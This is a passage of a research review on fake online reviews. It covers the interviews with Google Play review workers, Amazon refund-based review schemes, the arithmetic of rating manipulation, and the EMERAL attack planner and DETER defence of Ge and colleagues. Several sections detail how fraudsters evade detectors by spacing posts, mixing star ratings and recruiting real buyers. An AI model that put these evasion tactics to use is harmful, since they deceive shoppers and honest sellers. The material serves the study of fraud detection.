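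Hardt and colleagues instead recommend a stricter cut-off. If fraudsters can lower their scores by 1.9 points, the platform could lower the cut-off from 2 to 0.1. But this would also catch an honest diner with a three-month-old account and two reviews a fortnight, who scores 0.4. The approach works better for cases such as school admissions, where good applicants also have a reason to meet a stricter standard. Most diners don't know they have a score, so they won't change how they review to improve it. Fraudsters may also get past a strict cut-off. Even when Lowd and Meek set their spam filters strictly enough to block 10% of legitimate mail, changing 10 to 34 words was typically enough to get a spam message through.

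New accounts and products are even harder to judge because detectors have no history to compare them with. A change in the number of reviews cannot be calculated without an earlier month. Divergence from history compares a month's ratings with the whole record, and in the first month these are identical, so the score is 0 even if the seller bought every review. Sellers of new and less popular products also have more reason to cheat. Fraudsters have little data on what is normal for a new product either, but they can estimate it from the early months of other products on the site.

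A platform can treat newness as suspicious, as Ye and colleagues do for accounts with their youth score. This makes fraud harder but also penalises honest newcomers.

### Hiding one sign can expose another

Fraudsters are paid to have an effect, and that effect shows up in the data. This limits which features they can change, whereas the arithmetic so far treats each feature as something they can change separately. Any star rating is easy to choose, but a fraudster who is promoting a product can't give it two stars without working against the customer. Similarly, the spammer in the Apontador example could easily delete the phone number, but it is the reason for sending the message.

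Suppose the owner of the café from the first section had bought ten reviews with the café's usual mix of stars instead of ten five-star reviews. The share of positive ratings, the entropy and the divergence would all have looked normal, but two of the ten reviews would have been negative and the average would have stayed at 3.60. The number of reviews would still have doubled.

Hiding the volume of reviews creates other signs of fraud. A fraudster with nine jobs a fortnight could put five on the three-month-old account and four on a brand-new one. The accounts would score 1.9 and 2.0, so both would pass. But the targets would have reviews from a very young account, which is one of the signs Ye and colleagues check. If the fraudster used the same two accounts for one target after another, the review graph would link the accounts. Spreading the reviews over several months would hide the burst,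 but the rating would rise more slowly, and the praise would no longer fill the page that customers read first.

Ge and colleagues tested this argument by simulating fraudsters who tried to avoid several signals at once. They found only nine combinations worth evading. Evading the others left the fraudster with too little benefit or no workable set of ratings. This makes behavioural detection more robust than one would expect from how easily each feature can be faked.

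The protection works only if the detector measures both the feature the fraudster hides and the one that changes as a result. The made-up score uses posting rate and account age and ignores the targets, so it would miss the two accounts working together. The protection also depends on how much the fraudster needs to achieve. On a site that shows half stars, the café ended its ninth month one five-star review short of a higher displayed rating, and a single review hardly affects any of the signals.

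## What have working fraudsters been found to do?

Fraudsters know a good deal about what detectors look for, and some change their behaviour to avoid detection. The fullest evidence comes from Google Play, where app developers hire people to post five-star reviews because better ratings move an app up the search results. Rahman, Hernandez and colleagues (2019), in *The Art and Craft of Fraudulent App Promotion in Google Play*, interviewed 18 of these workers and examined accounts controlled by 39 others.

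### Interviews with 18 workers, accounts from 39

The researchers contacted 560 workers through freelancing sites and Facebook groups, and 72 replied. To qualify, a worker had to claim at least 100 Google Play accounts, a year's experience and 100 finished jobs. Twenty-five qualified, and 18 agreed to an interview. All 18 were men aged 19 to 29, and 13 lived in Bangladesh.

The other 39 workers, recruited the same way, each revealed at least 15 of their accounts. These 1,164 accounts had posted 21,767 reviews of 6,362 apps. To check that each worker really controlled the accounts he named, the researchers counted how often those accounts had reviewed the same apps. For 12 workers, every pair of accounts had at least one app in common, and for 30 workers at least three-quarters of the pairs did. For comparison, the researchers cite a figure of 0.163% for random accounts in Apple's Chinese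 app store.

Interviews like these can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. The 18 men interviewed were about 3% of those contacted. Because they sell a service, they had reason to exaggerate their skill and the size of their operations, and to keep their best methods secret. Recruiting through workers' adverts may miss those who rely on regular clients, and misses those Google has driven out of business.

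The account data have gaps too. The 39 workers claimed to control 211 accounts each on average, so they revealed about one in seven of their accounts, and they chose which ones. The researchers could collect only reviews that Google had not already deleted. Because the interviewees and the account holders were different people, nobody could check an interviewee's claims against his own accounts.

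Five of the interviewees said they worked alone, and the other 13 belonged to teams of at least ten. Some teams had offices, with separate staff to find jobs, create accounts and post reviews. One team of 13 claimed to have 80,000 accounts. Prices averaged $2.16 a review. Customers usually asked for screenshots as proof, and some workers replaced deleted reviews for free for the first few days. These workers lose money if Google deletes a review within the week, but if Google deletes it months later, the developer who paid for it bears the loss.

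The table sets the interviews and the accounts against five assumptions that detectors commonly make.

| Assumption | The 18 interviewees | The 39 workers' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews arrive in bursts | 16 had seen jobs that set a daily number of reviews | 17 workers posted in bursts and 9 spread reviews out (one did both) |
| A fraudster's accounts act in lockstep | 6 described fixed rotations, 8 described random or varied choices | 25 workers' accounts did, 14 workers' did not |
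| One account serves many targets | 6 had created accounts for a single review | About 19 reviews per account |
| Fake accounts have thin histories | 9 recruited people who had accounts of their own | No data |
| Reviewers never used the product | 14 waited, opened the app or used it first | No data |

### Bursts

Several interviewees said they argued with developers who wanted many reviews at once, warning that Google would notice. The rates they considered safe varied more than tenfold, and some adjusted the rate to the number of reviews an app already had. Ten extra reviews stand out far less on an app with many. One interviewee said, however, that some developers want a quick rise and don't care whether the reviews last.

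In the account data, bursts were still more common than slow posting. Of the 17 workers who posted in bursts, seven posted many reviews of an app in a day. The other ten posted only a few a day, but close together. A detector that counts weekly reviews would miss the second habit, because three reviews in an hour and three spread over a day give the same weekly total.

Slow posting makes campaigns longer. Some workers had reviewed the same app from their various accounts over more than a year, and the longest campaigns lasted more than four years. All 18 interviewees also said that developers had rehired them to promote an app again, often after bad reviews had lowered its rating.

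Later evidence from Google Play shows that bursts persist. Singh, Desur and colleagues (2022), in *Erasing Labor with Labor*, collected about 319,000 reviews of 60 apps that reward users for installing other apps. They separated ratings above an app's average from those below it, and used a program to look for sudden jumps in the number of reviews. Of the 50 most suspicious clusters of high ratings, 47 contained near-identical reviews, compared with 21 of the 50 low-rating clusters.

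The gap between 47 and 21 overstates the difference, since the high-rating clusters held about ten times as many reviews and so had far more chances to contain a match. The matching reviews were also very short, such as "good app" and "very good app", which honest users write too. Stronger evidence of fraud came from reviewers who admitted they had given five stars to earn credits. Because the program selects for bursts, it can't measure how much fraud arrives slowly.

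### Accounts that move together

Accounts act in lockstep when they review the same targets, often in the same order. Rahman and colleagues looked for this by finding sets of apps that at least half of a worker's accounts had reviewed. One worker had used nearly all of his 15 accounts on each of 40 apps, almost always in the same order. He reversed the order on one app, but this did not hide that the same accounts had reviewed it. At the other extreme, a worker with 17 accounts had reviewed 121 apps but used more than half of the accounts on only two of those apps.

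Good record-keeping seems to cause some of the lockstep. Several interviewees kept spreadsheets of their accounts and used the accounts in order, so that none did enough to look overused. But this also sends the same groups of adjacent accounts to one target after another.

Only a third of the interviewees described working like this, while nearly two-thirds of the workers who handed over their accounts showed lockstep in them. The interviewees may have made themselves sound more careful than they are, and the workers willing to hand over accounts may have been less careful to begin with.

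Choosing accounts at random weakens the overlap between them without removing it. If a hypothetical fraudster with 200 accounts picks 20 at random for each job, about 38% of all pairs of accounts will have reviewed at least one target in common after 50 jobs, though few pairs will share more than two. If the fraudster instead rotates ten fixed groups of 20, only about 10% of pairs will overlap, but each of those will share five targets. A detector that looks for repeated overlap would catch the rotation more easily than the random choice.

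The account data fit this. Fourteen of the 39 workers showed no clear lockstep, but only nine workers had fewer than three-quarters of their account pairs linked by a shared app, so at least five of the 14 had accounts that overlapped heavily. One worker's reviews were well spread through the day, which would help him evade a detector that looks for bursts of reviews, but pairs of the accounts he revealed had an average of 78 reviewed apps in common.

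### Accounts made for a single review

An account that reviews only one target has no other targets in common with other accounts. Six interviewees had taken jobs that required such accounts, and two of them quoted $8 and $10 a review, about four times the average price, because they could use each account they created only once. They believed that Google leaves these reviews up because a new account has no history to judge it by. New products are hard to score for the same reason.

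A detector that monitors the target of the reviews instead of the accounts, such as that of Ye and colleagues, can detect fraud from single-use accounts through a sudden rise in one-time reviewers. But the rule that Kaghazgaran and colleagues used to label Amazon fraudsters would miss these accounts, because it counted only people who had reviewed two or more advertised products.

It is unclear how common the tactic is. The interviewees also said that they never abandon an account unless Google closes it or filters all its reviews, which contradicts the reports of jobs that use an account only once. The accounts that the 39 workers listed can't settle the question, because workers would have little reason to list one they had used once and dropped.

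### Old accounts and real people

Twelve interviewees had seen jobs that accepted only old accounts. Two said they waited before using new accounts. Five had bought accounts, and one claimed to have bought 47,000. Some also logged in to idle accounts regularly to keep them active.

An old account can still contain few reviews besides paid ones. Eight of the interviewees said they did not review other apps as cover, and only one said his office team reviewed unrelated apps picked at random. Unpaid reviews take time, and most of these workers evidently thought they weren't worth it. A detector that relies on account age would therefore be easier to fool than one that also uses the account's past activity.

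Nine interviewees got realistic histories by recruiting ordinary people, whose fake reviews researchers call "organic" fraud. They gathered phone owners in online chat groups and sent them apps to review. The interviewees put the size of these groups at about 100 to 15,000 people. The members already use apps and sometimes review the ones they like, so their fake reviews are mixed with genuine ones. Seven interviewees said their recruits also reviewed other apps, and one said this was why he used real people and needed no other strategy.

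Fraudsters who recruit ordinary people also give up some control. One interviewee complained that careless recruits wrote comments such as "nice game" about apps that weren't games. Others had to check screenshots to make sure recruits hadn't reviewed the same app repeatedly from one phone. Some workers combined both kinds of account, so a single campaign could include some accounts that a detector would flag as suspicious and others that looked normal.

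### How many accounts survived

In May 2019, about a year after the 39 workers had revealed their accounts, 1,044 of the 1,164 accounts (90%) were still open. Two workers accounted for 65 of the 120 closures, and the other 37 together lost only about 5% of their accounts.

The high survival rate is poor evidence that disguise works, because accounts with an obvious pattern mostly survived too. Of the 37 workers who lost few accounts, at least 23 worked in lockstep. The workers also chose which accounts to reveal, and presumably left out any that Google had already closed.

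Google may also have acted against reviews instead of accounts. All 18 interviewees said it had deleted some of their reviews. Most estimated that it had deleted less than 5%, and four estimated between 10% and 20%.

The interviewees disagreed about why reviews were deleted. One kept his reviews to a few words because he thought Google might match patterns in longer ones. Another thought long reviews looked paid for, but also blamed some deletions on mistakes by Google, which he said removed genuine reviews too. Workers see only whether a review stays up, so each had built his own theory from a few cases. Rahman and colleagues could not tell which habits had kept accounts open either, because that would require experiments on a detection system that Google keeps secret.

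*Camouflage is NOT easy* reports that fraudsters on Tencent's app store in China have also learned to change their behaviour and spread out their activity. Its detection system starts with a small set of accounts whose text and behaviour mark them as fraudulent with high confidence. A graph model, which judges each account partly by its links, then searches for accounts in similar positions in the network, including distant ones. The system's precision was above 0.95, but precision does not measure how many fraudsters it missed. Because the search starts from the least careful fraudsters, the system would have more difficulty finding a group whose members are all careful and whose links look different.

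### Buyers who get their money back

Google Play is meant to accept reviews only from people who have installed the app. Four interviewees said they could get round this rule, and Rahman and colleagues confirmed by testing that it was possible. All 18 interviewees still said they kept apps installed for a while after reviewing them, because they believed that Google checks. Public reviews don't show how long someone used an app, so the researchers had to rely on what the interviewees told them.

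Many fake reviewers on Amazon actually buy the product. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (Oak and Shafiq, 2024) surveyed 74 people found through Facebook groups. About half were agents, who find reviewers for sellers, and the rest were buyers. A buyer orders the product at full price, posts a five-star review and sends the agent a screenshot. The seller then refunds the buyer outside Amazon, and the agent earns $4 or $5. *How Facebook fuels Amazon's fake reviews* (2022), an undercover investigation by the British consumer organisation Which?, found the same arrangement.

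Amazon's records of such an order show a real customer, payment and delivery, and the review counts as a verified purchase. Most of the customer's other orders may be genuine. The buyers in the survey lived in the United States, Canada and Britain, all had university degrees, and reported incomes from $25,000 to $230,000. One had built a fake-review classifier for an undergraduate thesis. They did not review for a living, and they posted too rarely to produce the bursts of reviews that expose professional reviewers.

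In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) followed about 23 Facebook groups a day in 2020. Each group carried an average of 568 requests for reviews daily, or about 13,000 a day in total, though sellers may have posted some products repeatedly. The researchers never saw a seller ask for bad reviews of a competitor. Such an attack would be expensive, because the seller would have to refund buyers the full price of the competitor's product, and the competitor would make the sale. The researchers also found that sellers bought fake reviews for some products that already had many reviews and high ratings, so a platform can't confine its checks to new or unpopular goods.

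Agents coach buyers to behave like ordinary shoppers by browsing before they order, waiting a while before they review, adding photos, and keeping a mixture of ratings on their record. Many agents prefer accounts with a paid Amazon membership because they believe Amazon removes fewer of those accounts' reviews. Only about a third of agents and a third of buyers mentioned adding photos or videos, the most common tactic.

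Sellers who have no part in the fraud could lose sales because of some of this disguise. Eleven buyers said they gave bad reviews to products they had bought for themselves, even when the products were good, so that their reviews would not all be positive.

The coaching can also create new signs of fraud. Agents tell buyers not to use discount coupons, which sellers want to keep for real customers. Oak and Shafiq suggest that a platform could look for shoppers who ignore an obvious discount or a cheaper, better-rated alternative. Recruited buyers have little reason to care about the price, since the seller will refund it.

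*The Fault in the Stars*, an earlier version of their study, tested how well public data could identify these products. The researchers compared 1,600 products from agents' lists with 1,600 similar ones that Amazon itself sold, which they assumed had no bought reviews. Using 36 features, including ratings, length, photos and helpful votes, the best model classified 82% of the products correctly, but about one in five of its flags was wrong. These results may overstate how well it detects bought reviews, because some features could have helped it distinguish Amazon's products from those of outside sellers.

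Amazon has much more data, but its visible removals were modest. Oak and Shafiq checked the 1,600 products from the agents' lists every week for six weeks. Nearly half lost no reviews, and Amazon took down only 20 of the products. Some sellers who lost reviews bought more. These counts exclude fake reviews that Amazon blocked before publication, so its real record is better than these figures by an unknown amount.

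### When platforms attack the market

Amazon had more success when it targeted the places where agents recruit. In July 2022 it sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups. The lawsuit named 147 of the 156 groups that Oak and Shafiq had been watching, and 142 of those 147 were gone by February 2023. Agents who had saved their buyers' contact details moved to private messaging services, and some had begun using chatbots to write reviews. Most agents said that when Amazon removes a product, the seller moves it to another shopping site. Oak and Shafiq still expected the trade to "grind to a halt", because private messages are a poor way to find new buyers.

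In October 2026 Osborne described markets for fake Amazon and Google reviews that still operate openly, and brokers whose methods of avoiding detection have kept pace with the platforms' efforts. Osborne also cites reports of Canadian professional practices paying for Google reviews. A Google review of a local business needs no purchase, so a broker can supply one without a parcel or a refund. Osborne's evidence shows that the trade has survived, but it doesn't measure how many of the reviews get past the platforms.

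Osborne wants Canadian law to make review sites detect and report fraud, and to impose harsher penalties on those involved. Social media companies would have to block more of the search terms that lead to review groups and vet their advertisers more closely. Three-quarters of the buyers in Oak and Shafiq's survey said they first came across the trade through targeted Facebook adverts, so vetting advertisers could cut off a main source of recruits.

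The report also questions whether the platforms want to stop the trade. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but has made no finding against the company. Oak and Shafiq point out that the refund scheme gives Amazon a financial reason to be cautious about stopping it. The buyers are paying customers, and Amazon earns money on every order that a seller later refunds.

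## Can a fraudster keep the ratings and timing looking normal and still raise the score?

A fraudster who spreads fake reviews over many months, as some of the Google Play workers did, still has to post enough of them to move the average. Suppose a café's genuine reviews average 3.6 stars and the owner wants 4.0. The genuine reviews fall 0.4 stars short of the goal on average, and each five-star fake exceeds it by one star. The owner therefore needs 40 fakes for every 100 genuine reviews, so 28.6% of all the reviews must be fake, however slowly they are posted.

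The general rule is:

fakes ÷ genuine reviews = (goal − genuine average) ÷ (fake average − goal)

Mixing in lower ratings makes the fakes look more natural, but the owner then needs more of them. If the fakes average 4.5 stars, their average is only half a star above the goal, so the owner needs 80 for every 100 genuine reviews, and 44% of all the reviews are fake. Fakes that average 4.0 stars can never raise the score to the goal, however many the owner buys.

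*Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026), an economic model of rating manipulation, uses the same arithmetic and adds the effect of rounding. A site that rounds to half stars displays 4 once the average reaches 3.75, so 12 fakes for every 100 genuine reviews are enough. The café in the first section, with 90 genuine reviews and ten fakes, was therefore one review short. A site that rounds to tenths displays 4.0 from 3.95, which takes about 33 fakes per 100 genuine reviews. The number of fakes needed rises steeply near the top of the scale. A product whose genuine reviews average 4.6 would need seven five-star fakes for every genuine review to display 5.0.

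The number of fakes needed also depends on how a site calculates its ratings. Yelp (2026) counts only recommended reviews, so if its software hides half of a fraudster's reviews, the fraudster has to post twice as many. But the software also hides some genuine reviews, and each one it hides reduces the number of fakes needed, as long as the rest still average 3.6. Amazon gives more weight to newer reviews and to verified purchases. If the café's 80 older reviews counted half as much as this month's ten, the owner could reach 4.0 with 20 fakes instead of 36, though those fakes would lose weight as they aged.

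### What a slow campaign costs

Genuine reviews keep arriving during a slow campaign, so the fraudster has to outweigh those too. The café starts with 80 genuine reviews and gets ten more each month, with an average rating of 3.6.

| Length of campaign | Genuine reviews by the end | Five-star fakes needed for 4.0 | Fakes per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90 | 36 | 36 |
| 6 months | 140 | 56 | 9.3 |
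| 1 year | 200 | 80 | 6.7 |
| 2 years | 320 | 128 | 5.3 |

The owner needs at least four fake reviews a month, because it takes four to offset each month's ten genuine ones. The owner must also keep buying four a month after reaching 4.0, or the average will start to fall. A patient owner can therefore replace a burst of 36 fakes with a steady five or six a month, but the café will then get about 50% more reviews than before, and all the extra ones will be five-star.

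The table assumes that new customers are as satisfied as the old ones, so it may understate how many fakes the fraudster needs. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, tracked the ratings of Amazon products whose sellers used the Facebook groups described earlier. After the recruiting stopped, the products' average weekly rating fell from 4.4 to 4.1 in eight weeks, and the share of one-star reviews rose substantially. If the café's higher rating drew in customers who gave it an average of 3.3, the fraudster would need seven fakes, not four, to offset each month's ten genuine reviews.

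### A program that plans the fraud

Ge and colleagues turned this trade-off into a program called EMERAL (Evasion via Maximum Entropy and Rating sAmpLing). It calculates how many fake reviews to add to a product in each time window, and what star ratings to give them, so that the standard behavioural measurements look normal. They built it because real examples of well-disguised fraud are scarce.

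In their threat model, the statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, the fraudster aims for a higher all-time average and a better place in a ranking of businesses by the current month's average. The ranking takes far fewer fake reviews to influence. Four five-star fakes would raise the café's monthly average from 3.6 to 4.0 but its all-time average only from 3.60 to 3.66.

The fraudster can read every public review and knows the published formulas, but may not know how the detector combines its measurements. Ge and colleagues consider a fraudster who knows nothing about the method, one who guesses a simple method such as averaging, and one who knows the exact method. The program plans only the number of reviews and their star ratings. It doesn't choose which accounts will post or what they will write, so its results can't show whether a detector would catch the accounts by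 their text or their links to one another.

EMERAL first keeps the number of fake reviews below a chosen percentile of past monthly increases in reviews. It then raises the average rating while keeping it within a small distance of the detector's forecast. The inflated average feeds into the next forecast, so a rise this month allows another next month.

Suppose the detector ignores rises in the café's average rating of up to 0.03 stars a month. To get that rise, the owner needs two five-star fakes in the first month and three in the second. By the thirteenth month, when the average is just short of 4.0, the same rise takes about 12 fakes, because the café has more reviews and each five-star review adds less as the average gets closer to 5. The number of reviews never changes by more than two or three from one month to the next, so a detector that checked only for sudden changes would not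 flag the campaign. A detector that compared the thirteenth month with the café's first year would find more than twice the usual number of reviews, but plenty of honest cafés also double their reviews in a year.

### Choosing the stars

The last part of the plan is the mix of stars. Of the mixes that reach the target average, EMERAL looks for the one that diverges least from the product's history. It can also require that entropy doesn't fall, or that the share of four- and five-star reviews stays under a limit.

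Without those extra limits, the program simply multiplies the historical share of each star value by a fixed factor, once for every star above one, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The café's usual shares from one star to five are 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30%, so fakes that average 4.5 need a factor of about 2.3. Roughly 63% of the fakes are then five-star, 27% four-star and 8% three-star, with almost nothing below. Out of ten fakes, that is about six fives, three fours and a three.

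| | Ordinary month | Ten five-star fakes added | Ten mixed fakes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Month's average | 3.60 | 4.30 | 4.05 |
| Rating entropy (bits) | 2.17 | 1.58 | 1.88 |
| Divergence from history (bits) | 0 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| All-time average | 3.60 | 3.74 | 3.69 |

The mixed fakes remove more than two-thirds of the divergence, but they reduce the rise in the all-time average by more than a third. The number of reviews doubles either way.

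EMERAL draws the star ratings for its fake reviews at random from the mix it has chosen and checks the result against all the limits. If the draw breaks a limit, it draws again, up to a set number of times. It posts nothing in that window if no draw works or no suitable mix exists.

### Nine attacks worth making

Ge and colleagues tested EMERAL on the 383 Amazon products described earlier and on 327 Yelp restaurants, which had 247,117 reviews in total and at least 37 months of reviews each. They used weekly windows for Amazon and monthly windows for Yelp. The program learned from 32 windows of each target's history and then attacked the last five.

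The simulated fraudster tried to keep each chosen measurement below the 80th percentile of its usual values. This limit is cautious because one ordinary window in five already scores higher. An inspector who opened only the top 1% of cases would therefore probably never reach the attacked ones from those measurements alone.

Ge and colleagues number the nine combinations worth evading E1 to E9, and all nine limit the number of reviews.

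| Attack | What else it keeps normal | Negative fakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Nothing | None | Worked in over 70% of windows; clear gains |
| E2 | Change in the number of reviews | None | As E1 |
| E3 | Departure from the forecast average | None | As E1 |
| E4 | Departure from the forecast, and change in the average | None | As E1 |
| E5–E9 | Departure from the forecast, and one or two measures of the mix of stars | Some | Possible less often; small gains |

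A fraudster could therefore keep the volume and the movement of the average within normal limits and still gain. Keeping the mix of stars normal too left little to gain, as the café arithmetic would suggest. Ge and colleagues call E4 the dominating attack because it hides three measurements at once without posting anything that works against the customer.

The simulated fraudster didn't need to know the detector's exact settings either. E4 relies on guessing how many past windows the detector uses for its forecast and where it sets its limits, but the attack improved the target's ranking by similar amounts across a wide range of wrong guesses.

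The gains were probably much larger for the monthly ranking than for the all-time average. The Amazon products had about 3,000 reviews each, so ten five-star fakes would raise an average of 4.2 by less than 0.003 stars. Even without a detector, moving the all-time average of a popular product takes many fakes. A fraudster who works on established products under these limits would be aiming for a place near the top of a monthly list, or targeting a site that gives recent reviews extra weight.

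### New products

A new product lacks that protection because it has few genuine reviews to outweigh. In *Hijacking online reviews*, Fujisaki and Yang (2026) simulated a site with 50 items where users tend to review whatever already has a high average. One malicious reviewer posted just two ratings, the highest possible for the worst item and the lowest possible for the best. When items had no earlier reviews, the worst item climbed many places because its false rating attracted more users. The damage was much smaller when each item began with two honest reviews, and with five or ten the effect on overall accuracy was close to negligible. A commercial campaign posts far more than one review per product, so real products would need more than five honest reviews for the same protection.

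For new products, EMERAL has to estimate what is normal from other products on the site. Ge and colleagues tested two plans for this case. One spreads the star ratings as evenly as possible while limiting the number of reviews, how much that number changes and how much the average rating changes. The other ignores the spread and posts as many five-star reviews as the same limits allow. The five-star plan produced a workable attack about twice as often and gained more per fake review, and the researchers concluded that early fraud is very attractive.

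The new products in these tests were unusual, however. The early attacks used the first 30 or so windows of targets that had long histories. On Yelp, that means the first two and a half years of a restaurant that went on to have at least 37 months of reviews. On Amazon, every product in the test eventually collected 1,000 reviews. Most new products never get that many, and a seller whose product gets two genuine reviews a month can add far fewer fakes unnoticed than one whose product gets 50.

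### How normal do real campaigns look?

Sellers don't necessarily take this much trouble. Among the products that He and colleagues followed, the weekly number of reviews nearly doubled once recruiting began, and the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to a peak of 4.5. If the products' other reviews still averaged 4.3, the extra ones must have averaged about 4.7. The extra reviews could have been mostly five-star fakes plus a few with lower ratings. Some of those may have come from genuine customers, since sales rose too. The rise in the rating began to fade after two weeks.

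Kaghazgaran, Alfifi and Caverlee (2019), in *TOmCAT*, tested how much worse a detector would do if such sellers hid their timing. They found 533 Amazon products in job adverts on RapidWorkers, then added 3,467 more that had at least seven reviews by reviewers who reused their own wording. Most campaigns bought only five to ten reviews. Some promoted newly launched products, and others followed a bad review with several good ones. When a five-star review followed a one- or two-star review on a targeted product, it arrived the same day in 71% of cases, compared with 13% for randomly chosen products.

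Their detector, a small neural network that used only the timing and order of a product's ratings, classified 84% of products correctly. The researchers then removed every feature that depended on timing, as though the fraudsters had disguised it perfectly, and accuracy fell to 69%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

A different model that used only the order of the star ratings brought accuracy back up to 79%. It could still detect a run of five-star reviews after a one-star review, even if the run took three months. It found 94% of the targeted products but also flagged 37% of the random ones, too many for a site to act on without other evidence. Kaghazgaran and colleagues acknowledge that a fraudster who copied the order of genuine ratings could escape this model too.

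Some of the apparent value of timing may come from popularity. The 3,467 added products had about 750 reviews each, and the random ones about 175. A product with four times as many reviews is more likely to get seven of them in five days, and to get a five-star review on the same day as a bad one, whether or not its seller cheats. So the fall from 84% to 69% is only a rough guide to how much a patient fraudster would gain.

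Kaghazgaran and colleagues point out that going slowly also carries a risk, because more genuine complaints can arrive while a seller is trying to bury a bad review.

### Retraining on generated attacks

A detector that has never seen a disguised campaign is unlikely to recognise one, and platforms have few confirmed examples to train on. The usual remedy is to generate attacks, add them to the training data and retrain the detector. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) used this approach on email spam and images of handwritten digits. Ge and colleagues applied it to reviews in a defence they call DETER (Defense via Evasion generaTion using EmeRal).

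DETER runs all nine attacks on the later windows of every long-established target and calculates the behavioural measurements for each window. It then trains a logistic regression, a standard model that adds up weighted features, on the combined windows from all the attacks to detect which windows were attacked. A separate model handles new products.

Ge and colleagues compared DETER with the best single measurement for each attack, chosen with hindsight, and with two ensembles of nine models, each model trained on a different attack. One ensemble uses the highest of the nine scores and the other uses their average. Two of the tests mixed the attacks, one in equal proportions and the other with E4 making up half. The table gives the AUCs.

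| Site and attack | Best single measurement | Ensemble, highest score | Ensemble, average score | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, equal mixture | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Amazon, half E4 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Amazon, E4 only | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Yelp, equal mixture | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Yelp, half E4 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Yelp, E4 only | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

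DETER did best against both mixtures on both sites. But five of the nine attacks in the equal mixture keep the distribution of stars normal and gain the fraudster little. DETER detected those five with AUCs of 0.95 or more, which raised its score for the mixture. A fraudster working for profit would choose among E1 to E4, against which DETER's AUC was between 0.74 and 0.92 on Amazon and between 0.71 and 0.78 on Yelp. On Yelp, both ensembles beat DETER against all four.

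E4 is the most important test because it is the attack a well-informed fraudster would choose. DETER has an AUC of 0.74 on this test, so about a quarter of the time it rates a randomly chosen clean window as more suspicious than a randomly chosen attacked one. That is better than chance, but a site that used DETER to decide which reviews to hide would make many mistakes.

### What the labels measure

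The test labels come from the attack generator itself. Ge and colleagues labelled a window "spammed" if EMERAL found a workable attack on it and "not spammed" if the program failed. The clean examples are therefore windows that EMERAL could not attack, and these may differ from the others even before the program adds any fakes.

Suppose a restaurant has an unusually busy month after a newspaper review. Its number of reviews is already above the limit, so EMERAL can't add any, and the month goes into the data as clean. In a quiet month EMERAL has room to add fakes, so it succeeds and the month goes in as spammed. A model could then score well by learning which months leave room for an attack. It might even learn to treat a quiet month as more suspicious than a busy one. A fairer test would score the same months twice, once with the fakes and once without.

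Two results suggest that this may have affected the scores. The attacks that hide the most measurements, E5 to E9, were the easiest to detect, although they should have been the hardest. On Yelp, the averaging ensemble had an AUC of at least 0.77 against each of the nine attacks separately, but only 0.70 against an equal mixture of them. The mixture may be harder because a month where E1 works and E5 doesn't counts as spammed under E1 and clean under E5, even though its genuine reviews are the same.

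The dataset that the simulated attacks were added to probably also includes real fraud that nobody has reliably labelled. If a restaurant has bought reviews every month for three years, more bought reviews will look normal to any method that compares the restaurant with its own past.

Ge and colleagues say DETER works whatever strategy the fraudster uses, but they tested it only on the nine strategies it had trained on and mixtures of them. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam text messages, retrained a language model on messages altered with extra characters and with invisible ones. Against other alterations of the same general kind, the model came within 2.3 percentage points of one trained on the full range of attacks. But the retraining did not protect it sufficiently against attacks that worked by a different mechanism, such as changes to how a computer encodes the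 characters. DETER is similarly vulnerable to kinds of campaign that EMERAL can't generate.

The researchers also argue that a site could publish DETER without helping fraudsters. The number of reviews and the change in the average are among the measurements DETER weights most heavily, and the researchers reason that evading all of its measurements at once would leave fraudsters too little profit. They base this on the earlier experiments and did not run a new attack against the finished detector. E4 already keeps both the number of reviews and the change in the average low, and it remains the hardest attack to detect.

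DETER makes little use of departure from the forecast, possibly because of an error in the formula. The published version counts only cases where the average falls below its forecast, but promotion raises the average. If the researchers' program used that version, the measurement could hardly have helped.

Ge and colleagues state in their abstract that some attacks "can fail all detection signals" and that no fraudster can evade too many signals at once. Their results for established products support a weaker version of each claim. Against E4, the best single measurement had an AUC of 0.75 on Amazon and 0.69 on Yelp, which is poor but well above guessing. On the second claim, the results show only that EMERAL found no profitable way to evade more signals, under one set of limits and with every fake counted against the target's own history. A fraudster doesn't need to evade every signal, because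 a few well-spaced fakes among hundreds of genuine reviews barely affect most of them.

After finding a suspicious month, a detector still has to find the fake reviews in it. Ge and colleagues used SpEagle, an existing detector that scores each review from its features and its links in the review graph, and multiplied each score by the suspicion score of the month in which the review appeared. On YelpChi and YelpNYC, month scores from the retrained detectors improved the ranking of individual reviews more than month scores from the other methods did. In this test, though, the program posted the fakes from randomly chosen existing accounts, most of which belonged to ordinary reviewers with their own histories. A real fraudster has a limited stock of accounts and has to reuse them for the next customer.

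## Does catching more fake reviews mean less damage?

Some of a fraudster's accounts are more useful than others, because readers tend to trust Yelp's Elite reviewers more than newcomers. A detector that catches fifty fake reviews from new accounts and misses four from Elite accounts has high recall, but those four may help the target more than the fifty would have.

Staff can also inspect only the top of the ranked list, which a mass of crude fakes can fill. Staff remove them and the detector's accuracy looks good, while the elite fakes further down stay up. In their 2020 paper on Nash reinforcement learning, Dou and colleagues therefore trained a detector called Nash-Detect to reduce the damage done by the fakes it misses, however many there are.

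### Putting a price on a missed review

To measure damage, the researchers borrowed a revenue formula from Luca's study of Yelp restaurants:

revenue = 1 + 0.035 × (target's average rating − average of all reviews on the site) + 0.036 × (target's average rating from elite accounts)

The 1 is baseline revenue, so 0.035 means 3.5% of it. If both of the target's averages rise by a star, revenue rises by 7.1%, within the 5% to 9% that Luca found.

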